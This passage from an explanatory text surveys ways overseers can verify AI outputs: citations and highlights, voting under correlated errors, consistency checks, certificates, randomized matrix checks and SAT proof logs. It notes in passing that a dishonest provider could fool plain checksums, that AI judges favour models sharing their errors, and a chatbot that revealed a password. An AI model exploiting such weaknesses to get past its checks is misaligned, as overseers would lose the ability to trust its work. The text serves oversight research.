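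Putting the evidence in front of readers doesn't always solve the problem. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested Highlighted Chain-of-Thought, in which the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the important facts. It then writes out its reasoning, with the same tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colors, so a reader can match each tagged fact in the answer with its source in the question. No program checks that the model placed the tags correctly.

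The technique made the models two to three percentage points more accurate on most kinds of task. To test its effect on people, the researchers had 63 students each judge ten answers to math and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | Average time | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
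|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62.38 s | 78.82% | 72.21% |
| With highlights | 47.26 s | 84.48% | 54.83% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. With highlights, they did little better than chance at recognizing wrong answers.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the highlights could still improve accuracy overall. By the study's figures, this happens once more than about 75% of the answers are correct. But overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most to an overseer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. With highlights, users would judge about 815 correctly instead of 782, but they would also accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. If a wrong payment costs much more than a second look at a correct one, the highlights do harm. (This assumes that people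 would behave the same way when fewer answers are wrong.)

### Why some references help readers find errors

An earlier study found the opposite effect. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, linked phrases in AI summaries of medical notes to passages in the original notes. Hovering over a phrase highlighted the matching passage beside it. On tricky questions about summaries that contained real AI errors, 20 participants answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. With the links, they also took 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9.

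The difference may lie in what the reader sees after following the reference. According to one of the medical summaries, the doctor had ordered tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The link led to a line in the note that described the condition as stable and continued the current treatment, so the reader could see the contradiction at once. In a math problem, a highlight may correctly show that the number 12 comes from the question when the model's mistake was to add it instead of multiplying. The highlight then draws attention to a correct part of the answer.

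Experts found that 129 of the 159 medical links were completely correct, and most of the wrong ones came from errors in the summary itself. Checking and correcting a summary and its links took an expert 10 to 25 minutes. A typical note had only 300 words, so most overseers would be better off reading the note itself.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article. Another got three passages that a conventional search program had selected because they shared words with the answer. The third got an explanation from an AI that had been told to justify the answer.

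| Evidence | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in acceptance are too large for that. The figures imply that people caught roughly 80% of the wrong answers with the passages, 74% with the full article and 40% with the AI explanation. The passages may work less well for answers that draw on a whole article, such as lists and summaries.

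A better layout can also make reasoning easier to refute. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students solutions to math problems in one of four formats. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text, 80.6% with text they could step through with color-coded numbers, 82.5% with a layout like computer code, and 85.6% with a diagram that had a node for each value and arrows for the calculations. They found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with the diagram, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. They were also slightly faster with the diagram, at 57.9 seconds compared with 64.7, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

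These formats also use colored highlights, yet they improved error detection. One reason may be that they display each calculation separately, so a student can reject a single step without following the whole argument. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who doubted every solution would usually have been right. The study therefore can't show whether the diagrams would make people too trusting of a system that is usually right.

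### References that save work

A reference saves overseers work if a program tests it or if a person can use it to refute a wrong claim quickly. Otherwise, it can make the answer look more reliable without making it easier to check.

In the payment report, a script can test most of the references without involving the manager. It opens each digital invoice at the line the agent cited and rejects the row if the amount there differs from the one in the report. It should also require the words "total due" on that line, so that the agent can't cite the amount before tax. A missing reference should count as a failure, because otherwise the agent could avoid the check by leaving the reference out.

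For scanned invoices, the software can show an image of the cited line next to the amount in the report. The manager can then spot a mismatch, such as $1,820 in the report and $1,280 on the invoice, without opening a file. This would probably work better than a link, which most people wouldn't click.

Some claims need more judgment. If the agent recommends withholding a payment because the contract allows it, a script can confirm that the quoted clause exists, but the manager has to decide whether it applies. The agent can make that decision easier by putting one claim in each sentence and quoting enough of the contract to support the whole claim, including any exceptions.

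## Consistency across repeated and related answers

If an invoice exists only as a scan, a script can't look up the amount at the line the agent cited, but it can compare the report with one from a separate run of the agent. Suppose each run misreads 20 amounts out of 1,000. If the runs err independently, the script finds about 40 mismatches, which include almost every error. If both runs make the same mistake on 10 invoices, the script finds only 20 mismatches and accepts 10 wrong amounts. The accounts manager sees fewer mismatches in the second case and might conclude that the reports are more accurate.

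### The arithmetic of voting

With three or more answers, a script can also choose among them. The usual method, self-consistency, samples several answers from one model and takes the most common one. Suppose a model answers a question five times, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five answers are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

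Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%, or less if the wrong answers differ from each other.

Now suppose that half of the errors are shared. On 5% of questions, all five answers contain the same mistake. On the rest, each answer is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, so each answer's overall error rate is still 10%. The majority is now wrong 5.1% of the time. More votes barely help, because even a thousand answers would all be wrong on the same 5% of questions. The vote on those questions is also unanimous, so the overseer sees no sign of a mistake.

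A standard formula converts *n* answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two answers, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.47, so the five answers are worth 1.7 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when there are many answers. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters.

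Voting can also make a model less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. The amount of agreement among a few sample answers didn't reveal which problems these were.

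### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Engineers used voting long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to do the same job, and the programs vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs.

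Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so contact between classmates can't explain the overlap. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

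Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

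Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

### Better models share more of their errors

Large studies of language models found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend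 among 130 models. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

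Weaker models can add independent information because they err on different questions, but this is useful only if they are also accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to being equivalent to 3.8. Its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three strong judges.

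Even unanimous agreement among models can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. People often disagree on this task too, so some of the mismatches may not be clear errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

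Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same models with and without reasoning. For one model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same math problem would match rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning. But reasoning also left fewer problems on which the model was usually wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out, so on those math problems, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

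Asking a model the same question again can add almost no information. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, math solutions and programs. They estimated that the correlation between the judgments underlying these votes had a median of 1.00 for repeated votes by the same model and an average of about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families.

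Li and Hai also derive the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters. If each voter is right with probability *p*, it is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the judgments. With voters that are right 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 4.9%. So the earlier example, in which half of the errors were shared, is fairly realistic for a panel of different models.

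### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when the errors are random slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand.

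Their system splits the work into the smallest possible steps:

1. The software asks GPT-4.1 mini for a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns its move and the new position.
2. The software discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens.
3. It collects more answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other.
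4. The new position from the winning answer goes into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers to a step are identical, which is the worst case. If the winner must lead by *k* votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With *p* = 0.999 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of an error on any one step is about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. Each additional vote in the required lead makes an error roughly a thousand times less likely, so even much longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. Most steps need only three answers, and the software collects more only where answers disagree. The system completed all the moves without an error.

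The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Discarding suspicious answers helped with the errors that were not independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When software repaired malformed answers, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps. Even with suspicious answers discarded, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

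The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had exactly one right answer, which let the software count votes by comparing text. The position contained everything the model needed, and the steps were about equally easy. The researchers also knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before choosing how large a vote lead to require.

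Extracting an amount from a clear invoice is a similar task, but deciding whether a contract permits the company to withhold payment is different because answers can vary in wording and a model may misunderstand the clause every time. Meyerson and colleagues got promising early results from a version in which models also vote on how to divide a task, but they leave the broader problem to future work.

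### Approval by several checkers

Voting among answers works only if the same answer comes up repeatedly. For a letter or a long report, several AI checkers can instead vote on whether to accept a single answer. In Watts and Sokol's method (*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, 2026), a model writes an answer, *n* checkers each approve or reject it, and the model tries again unless at least *k* approve.

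They tested it on a math problem in which a user pushes GPT-4o mini, an older small model, toward a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Each checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. If three of six checkers must approve, these rates imply the following for 1,000 answers:

| | Written | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 380 | 361 |
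| Wrong answers | 620 | 66 |

Watts and Sokol's formula predicts that about 15% of the approved answers would be wrong. In the experiment, 15.6% were wrong, and each approved answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. (They give the threshold as four of six, but their formula and reported predictions fit three of six. With a threshold of four, under 4% of approved answers should be wrong.) In a second test, the method reduced failures from 22% to 3.2% on a chatbot that sometimes revealed a password.

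Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers increases, provided that the answer the checkers approve most often is a good one. If the checkers approve some wrong answer more often than any right one, adding checkers and raising the threshold makes that wrong answer more likely to be selected. Testing a hundred answers to one problem can't rule out the existence of such a wrong answer.

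The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Li and Hai's experiments, choosing the threshold this way reduced average losses by 13% compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation assumed independent errors. Accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to 16%. In the payment report, sending money to the wrong account is worse than a delay, so the manager should require more approvals. The same rule could combine results from other kinds of checkers, such as separately written proof checkers.

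### Questions whose answers constrain each other

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, but asking a related question sometimes can. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how an answer must change, or stay the same, when the question changes in a known way. A checker can test such a relation without knowing the right answer. The checker for modular exponentiation did this when it compared a program's answers for different exponents.

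For multiple-choice questions, one relation is that changing the order of the options shouldn't change the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found questions on which every run chose the same wrong option, even with different models. Althoubi reports that when the options were reordered, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Much of the agreement had come from the position of the options rather than their content, which repeating the questions with the options in the same order would not have revealed.

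Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such relations when a model's answers are too hard for people to judge, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). For example, a chess position and its mirror image should get the same evaluation if neither side can castle. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to their record.

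For forecasts, the laws of probability supply many relations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turned them into a benchmark, which includes these four checks:

| Check | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100% | 60% and 55% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 60% and 70% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A can't be more likely than B | 40% for "by June", 30% for "by December" |
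| And/or | The probabilities of A and B add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B" | 50% + 40%, but 30% + 70% |

Incoherent forecasts imply a sure loss for anyone who bets on them. Suppose a model puts the chance that a supplier delivers by Friday at 60%, and in a separate session puts the chance that it doesn't at 55%. Someone who trusts both forecasts would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the delivery arrives by Friday, and $55 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $115 together, and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $15 whatever happens. If the forecasts added up to only 85%, the same person would sell both tickets for a total of $85 and then owe $100.

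The size of the violation also gives a minimum for the error. Correct probabilities would add up to 100%, so at least one of the two forecasts is off by at least 7.5 percentage points, though the check can't identify which. Scaling the forecasts down to 52% and 48% would make them coherent but add no information about the delivery. The two questions need separate sessions, because a model that sees both can subtract its first answer from 100%, and the check then tests only subtraction.

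### Consistent and wrong

When answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, provided the relation being checked really holds. It may not hold if a careless paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, or if the question is open and two different answers can both be good. Consistent answers can still be wrong or useless. For example, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance is useless but passes all four checks in the table.

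Answers can be consistent and still wrong if they all follow from one false belief. For example, a model that wrongly believes a supplier is reliable may give a high probability of delivery by Friday, a higher one of delivery by Monday and a low one of no delivery. Different models may also share the same false belief. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the correlation across six models rose from 0.42 for events before their training data ended to 0.62 for later events, whose outcomes the models couldn't have known.

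Consistency checks are weakest against mistakes that a model repeats every time. Althoubi summarizes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that tried to detect errors by measuring how much a model's answers varied in meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the method scored 0.88 on errors where the answers varied and 0.46 on errors where the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

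To expose a mistake in the first answer, a second answer should rely on something other than what caused the mistake. If a smudge on a scan makes $1,280 look like $1,820, another run on the same scan will probably repeat the error, and a different model may too. The agent could instead read the amount from the purchase order, which doesn't have the smudge.

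## Certificates for computed results

Some computed answers can come with data that proves them correct, which a second matching answer can't do because both could be wrong. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply such data. Given an input *x*, a certifying algorithm returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*. A short checker then reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*.

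Suppose the accounts manager asks the agent to divide the staff who approve payments into two teams, so that no two people with a conflict of interest are on the same team. If this is possible, the certificate is the list of teams, and the checker confirms that every conflict is between people on different teams. If it is impossible, the certificate is a loop of conflicts with an odd number of people in it. For example, Ana has a conflict with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana. People around the loop must alternate between the teams, so with an odd number the last person ends up on the same team as the first. The checker confirms that the conflicts are real and counts the people. (In mathematical terms, the agent returns either a two-coloring of a graph or an odd cycle.)

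The manager can rely on this certificate without knowing why every impossible case contains an odd loop. That theorem is needed only for completeness, meaning that a correct program can always find a certificate. The argument about alternating teams is enough to establish soundness. The checker rejects a correct answer if its certificate is wrong, so a rejection doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

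Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted this approach because of a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. One LEDA program determined whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network for which the program had answered "no". They needed days to find the bug. When it answers "no", the program now also outputs a part of the network that has one of two patterns known to make such a drawing impossible. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 problems that have certifying algorithms.

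### Proving that a plan is the best one

A certificate can also prove that no better answer exists. Suppose the company has $40,000 for paying invoices early. Supplier X gives a 3% discount for early payment and has $20,000 of unpaid invoices. Supplier Y gives 2% and has more unpaid invoices than the company can afford to pay. Let *x* and *y* be the early payments to each, in units of $10,000. The savings, in hundreds of dollars, are 3x + 2y, and the agent has to solve a *linear program*:

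maximize 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The agent answers x = 2 and y = 2, which saves 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, or $1,000. As a certificate it adds two numbers, 2 and 1, one for each of the first two limits. The checker multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

2(x + y) + 1x ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 2

3x + 2y ≤ 10

The left side now equals the savings, so every plan within the limits saves at most 10. The agent's plan saves 10, so no allowed plan is better.

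The checker has to confirm four things:

1. The plan respects the limits: 2 + 2 ≤ 4, 2 ≤ 2, and neither payment is negative.
2. The certificate contains no negative numbers, which would reverse the inequalities.
3. The combined limits count each payment at least as heavily as the savings do: 2 + 1 ≥ 3 for *x* and 2 ≥ 2 for *y*.
4. The savings and the upper bound are equal: 10 = 10.

Checking the certificate for a problem with *m* limits and *n* variables takes about 2*mn* multiplications, or roughly two passes through the table of coefficients. A solver usually has to work through the table many times.

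A plan that isn't the best has no valid certificate. If the agent proposed x = 1 and y = 3, which saves 9, it would need numbers that prove an upper bound of 9, and none exist. The numbers 2 and 0 would give a bound of 8, but they fail the third test because they give x a coefficient of 2, and it must be at least 3.

Mathematicians call the certificate's numbers *dual values*. They also show how much relaxing each limit would save. An extra $10,000 in cash would save $200, and an extra $10,000 of invoices from supplier X would save $100. A theorem called strong duality guarantees that matching dual values exist whenever a linear program has a best solution, but the checker doesn't depend on the theorem.

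Most solvers round their numbers, so the savings and the bound may differ in the last digits. In one remedy that McConnell and colleagues describe, the solver also reports which limits determine the solution, and the checker then recomputes both values as exact fractions.

Duality alone often can't prove a solution optimal when the variables must be whole numbers, for example if the company can't pay part of an invoice. The same problem arises in finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because a trip either uses a road or doesn't. In one example with six cities, the shortest trip has length 10, but dual values prove only that no trip is shorter than 9. The solver can split the problem into trips that use a certain road and trips that don't, and dual values then prove that no trip in either case is shorter than 10. Researchers certified a shortest trip through 85,900 cities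 in this way, but hard problems can require an enormous number of cases, each with its own dual values.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some answers don't need a certificate, because the checker can test them with random numbers. Matrix multiplication is an important example, because language models spend most of their computation on it. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of whether a matrix C really is their product, which takes only about 3n²:

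1. The checker picks a vector *r* whose entries are randomly 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies B by *r*, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by *r*.
4. It rejects C if the two results differ.

A correct product always passes the test, but an incorrect one can pass too. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) gives a small example. A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their product is also the identity, but the proposed C has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). With *r* = (1, 1), the correct product and C both give (1, 1), so the test misses the error. With *r* = (1, 0), the correct product gives (1, 0) and C gives (0, 0), so the test catches it. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

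A single trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, changing the entry of *r* that multiplies this one from 0 to 1 changes the result, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing it is below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the trillion needed to compute the product.

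The saving in time depends on making random choices. The same 2026 paper proves that for real matrices, the time needed to check a product without them grows with the same exponent as the time needed to compute it.

A customer can use the test to check that a cloud provider ran the language model it was paid to run. *Maverick* (2026) notes that one trial can be enough when the random numbers come from a larger range. In a finite number system with *p* elements, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/p. But the test saves no computation on a single matrix-vector product, which is the main operation when a model generates one token at a time for one user. If the matrix stays the same, as a model's weights do, the customer can do most of the computation once in advance with a secret random vector and reuse the result.

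Rounding makes the test less precise, because two correct calculations of the same product can differ slightly and the checker has to tolerate such differences. In experiments in *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the test caught between 48% and 83% of errors about as large as the tolerance, depending on the random numbers. The paper also measured the test's overhead on three kinds of hardware and found that, relative to the multiplication itself, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the matrices.

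### Checksums inside the computation

Designers can also build redundancy into the calculation itself. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) traces this method to work by Huang and Abraham in 1984. The method is useful because processors sometimes produce wrong results without warning, as Google and Meta have reported. Error-correcting memory doesn't help when the error arises during the calculation.

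Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Before multiplying, the software adds the column sums of A, (4, 6), as an extra row, and the row sums of B, (11, 15), as an extra column. Multiplying these along with everything else gives the sums that the product should have. If the processor then returns 52 instead of 50 in one position, the result looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum of row | Expected |
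|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | **52** | **95** | **93** |
| Sum of column | 62 | **74** | | |
| Expected | 62 | **72** | | |

The mismatches locate the wrong entry and show that it is 2 too high, as the control totals did for the repair firm's invoices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the extra row and column add only about 0.02% to the number of multiplications.

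*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a way to locate an error from the row alone, if it is the only one in that row. A second checksum multiplies the first entry by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and adds the results. Here the error raises the plain sum by 2 and the weighted sum by 4, so it is in column 4 / 2 = 2. Because of rounding, the check again needs a tolerance, which misses errors if it is too loose and causes false alarms if it is too tight. Protecting the whole model may not be necessary. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that checksums on selected layers prevented most of the accuracy loss from hardware faults, with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

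Plain checksums are weaker than Freivalds' test against deliberate errors. If four entries form the corners of a rectangle, adding 1 to two diagonally opposite corners and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. Hardware is unlikely to fail this way, but a dishonest provider could make these changes. It couldn't reliably pass Freivalds' test with a wrong result, because the test uses a random vector that the provider doesn't know. Both methods check only whether the machine multiplied the matrices correctly, so they can't detect a false answer from a model that ran correctly.

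### Proofs that no solution exists

Programs called SAT solvers determine whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. Many problems in scheduling, circuit design and security can be put in this form. If a solution exists, the solver returns it and a checker tests it against the conditions, but if the solver answers "no solution", the user has nothing to inspect.

*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that this hid bugs in early solvers until long after people had started using them. Developers therefore made their solvers log a proof of every "no solution" answer. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required such proofs since 2016, and wrong results there are now rare.

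Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example with two choices, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The proof has two more lines:

- Line 5 says that *x* must be true, and cites lines 1 and 2. If *x* were false, line 1 would require *y* and line 2 would forbid it.
- Line 6 says that there is a contradiction, and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, line 3 requires *y* and line 4 forbids it.

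In the LRAT format, each step of a proof cites the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker just follows the citations and never has to search. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking these proofs now takes less time than the solver takes to find them. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the citations, which makes proofs easier to write, but the checker must then find which earlier lines matter.

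Such proofs can be enormous. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. They found a coloring that works up to 7,824, which a computer can check in a second. They also proved that none works up to 7,825, where the number of possible colorings has 2,356 digits.

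"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" describes a solver that split the problem into a million cases and wrote a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor hours, and checking it took about 16,000. The proof was too large to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that lists how the solver split up the cases. Anyone can use the file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it.

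A simple program can read this proof, although no person could. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, in which the researchers generated the proof again and used a formally verified checker. The checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory, although the proof had grown to 389 terabytes in a more detailed format. Checking took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as solving. *Schur Number Five* (2017) presented a two-petabyte proof of another coloring result, which took a little over 36 years of processor time to check. Bryant and colleagues are working on shorter proofs, in which the solver proves a repeated pattern once and then reuses it.

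### Solvers and checkers written by AI

Proof logs make it safer to use solvers that nobody has read. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents repeatedly rewrite SAT solvers that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT competition, while the competition's winner solved 334. The system automatically discarded four versions that gave wrong results or invalid proofs.

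Producing certificates can be harder than producing answers. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a solver for a richer kind of logic that nearly matched established solvers on one class of problems. Generating proofs was the hardest part and took a lot of human guidance. The solver still fails to produce valid proofs for some problems.

Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write new checkers and formally prove that they accept only valid certificates. Comparing them with existing tools exposed errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. One widely used checker, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution. The new checkers rejected every bad certificate, and one of them was as fast on large proofs as the fastest unverified checker.

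### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

A perfect checker can still accept a proof about the wrong problem. Philipp found a solver that ignored commands to withdraw earlier conditions. It answered "no solution" and supplied a valid proof, but for a problem that still included the withdrawn conditions. To prevent this, the checker must read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

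The translation from the original question into logic also needs checking. For the coloring problem, Heule and colleagues used a 19-line translation program, which a person can check by hand. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) describes a second, independently written translation program that rebuilds the formulas from their definitions so that the researchers can compare the two versions.

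The payment plan has the same weakness. If the agent omits the constraint that supplier X has only $20,000 of unpaid invoices, it will recommend paying X the full $40,000. The savings come to 12, and the dual value 3 proves that no plan does better, since 3(x + y) ≤ 12. The certificate is valid, but the company would pay $20,000 for invoices that don't exist.

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) tests how often language models make such mistakes when they turn a verbal description into an optimization problem. It gives three models 173 problems, each worded in two ways, and compares the results with reference versions. One part of the software searches for certificates. A separate part receives only the two versions being compared, a map between their variables and the proposed certificate, and recomputes everything in exact fractions, so it doesn't rely on the solver's verdict or on anything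 the language model wrote about its answer.

The software proves that two versions allow the same plans by showing that every limit in each one follows from the limits in the other. For example, adding x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2 gives 2x + y ≤ 6, so the certificate for that limit is the pair of multipliers 1 and 1. A single plan that satisfies only one version proves that the two differ. If the agent left out x ≤ 2, the plan x = 4, y = 0 would satisfy its version but not the reference.

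| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable outputs, out of 346 | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Usable outputs with a proven difference from the reference | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Outputs whose variables the software could match to the reference | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Matched outputs for which it could decide whether the allowed plans are the same | 114 | 45 | 87 |

All 109 outputs with a proven difference would have passed a check that only tests whether the code runs. The separate checker confirmed all 731 pieces of evidence behind the reported results. But the software often found no proof either way and reported "unknown". It also does not accept dual values as proof of optimality when variables must be integers. The true number of faulty outputs may therefore be higher than 109.

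This method needs a correct reference version like the one in a benchmark. The accounts manager usually doesn't have one, so they would have to read the limits and compare them with the company's situation. That is still much less work than finding the best plan, at least when the list of limits is short.

### Which tasks have short certificates

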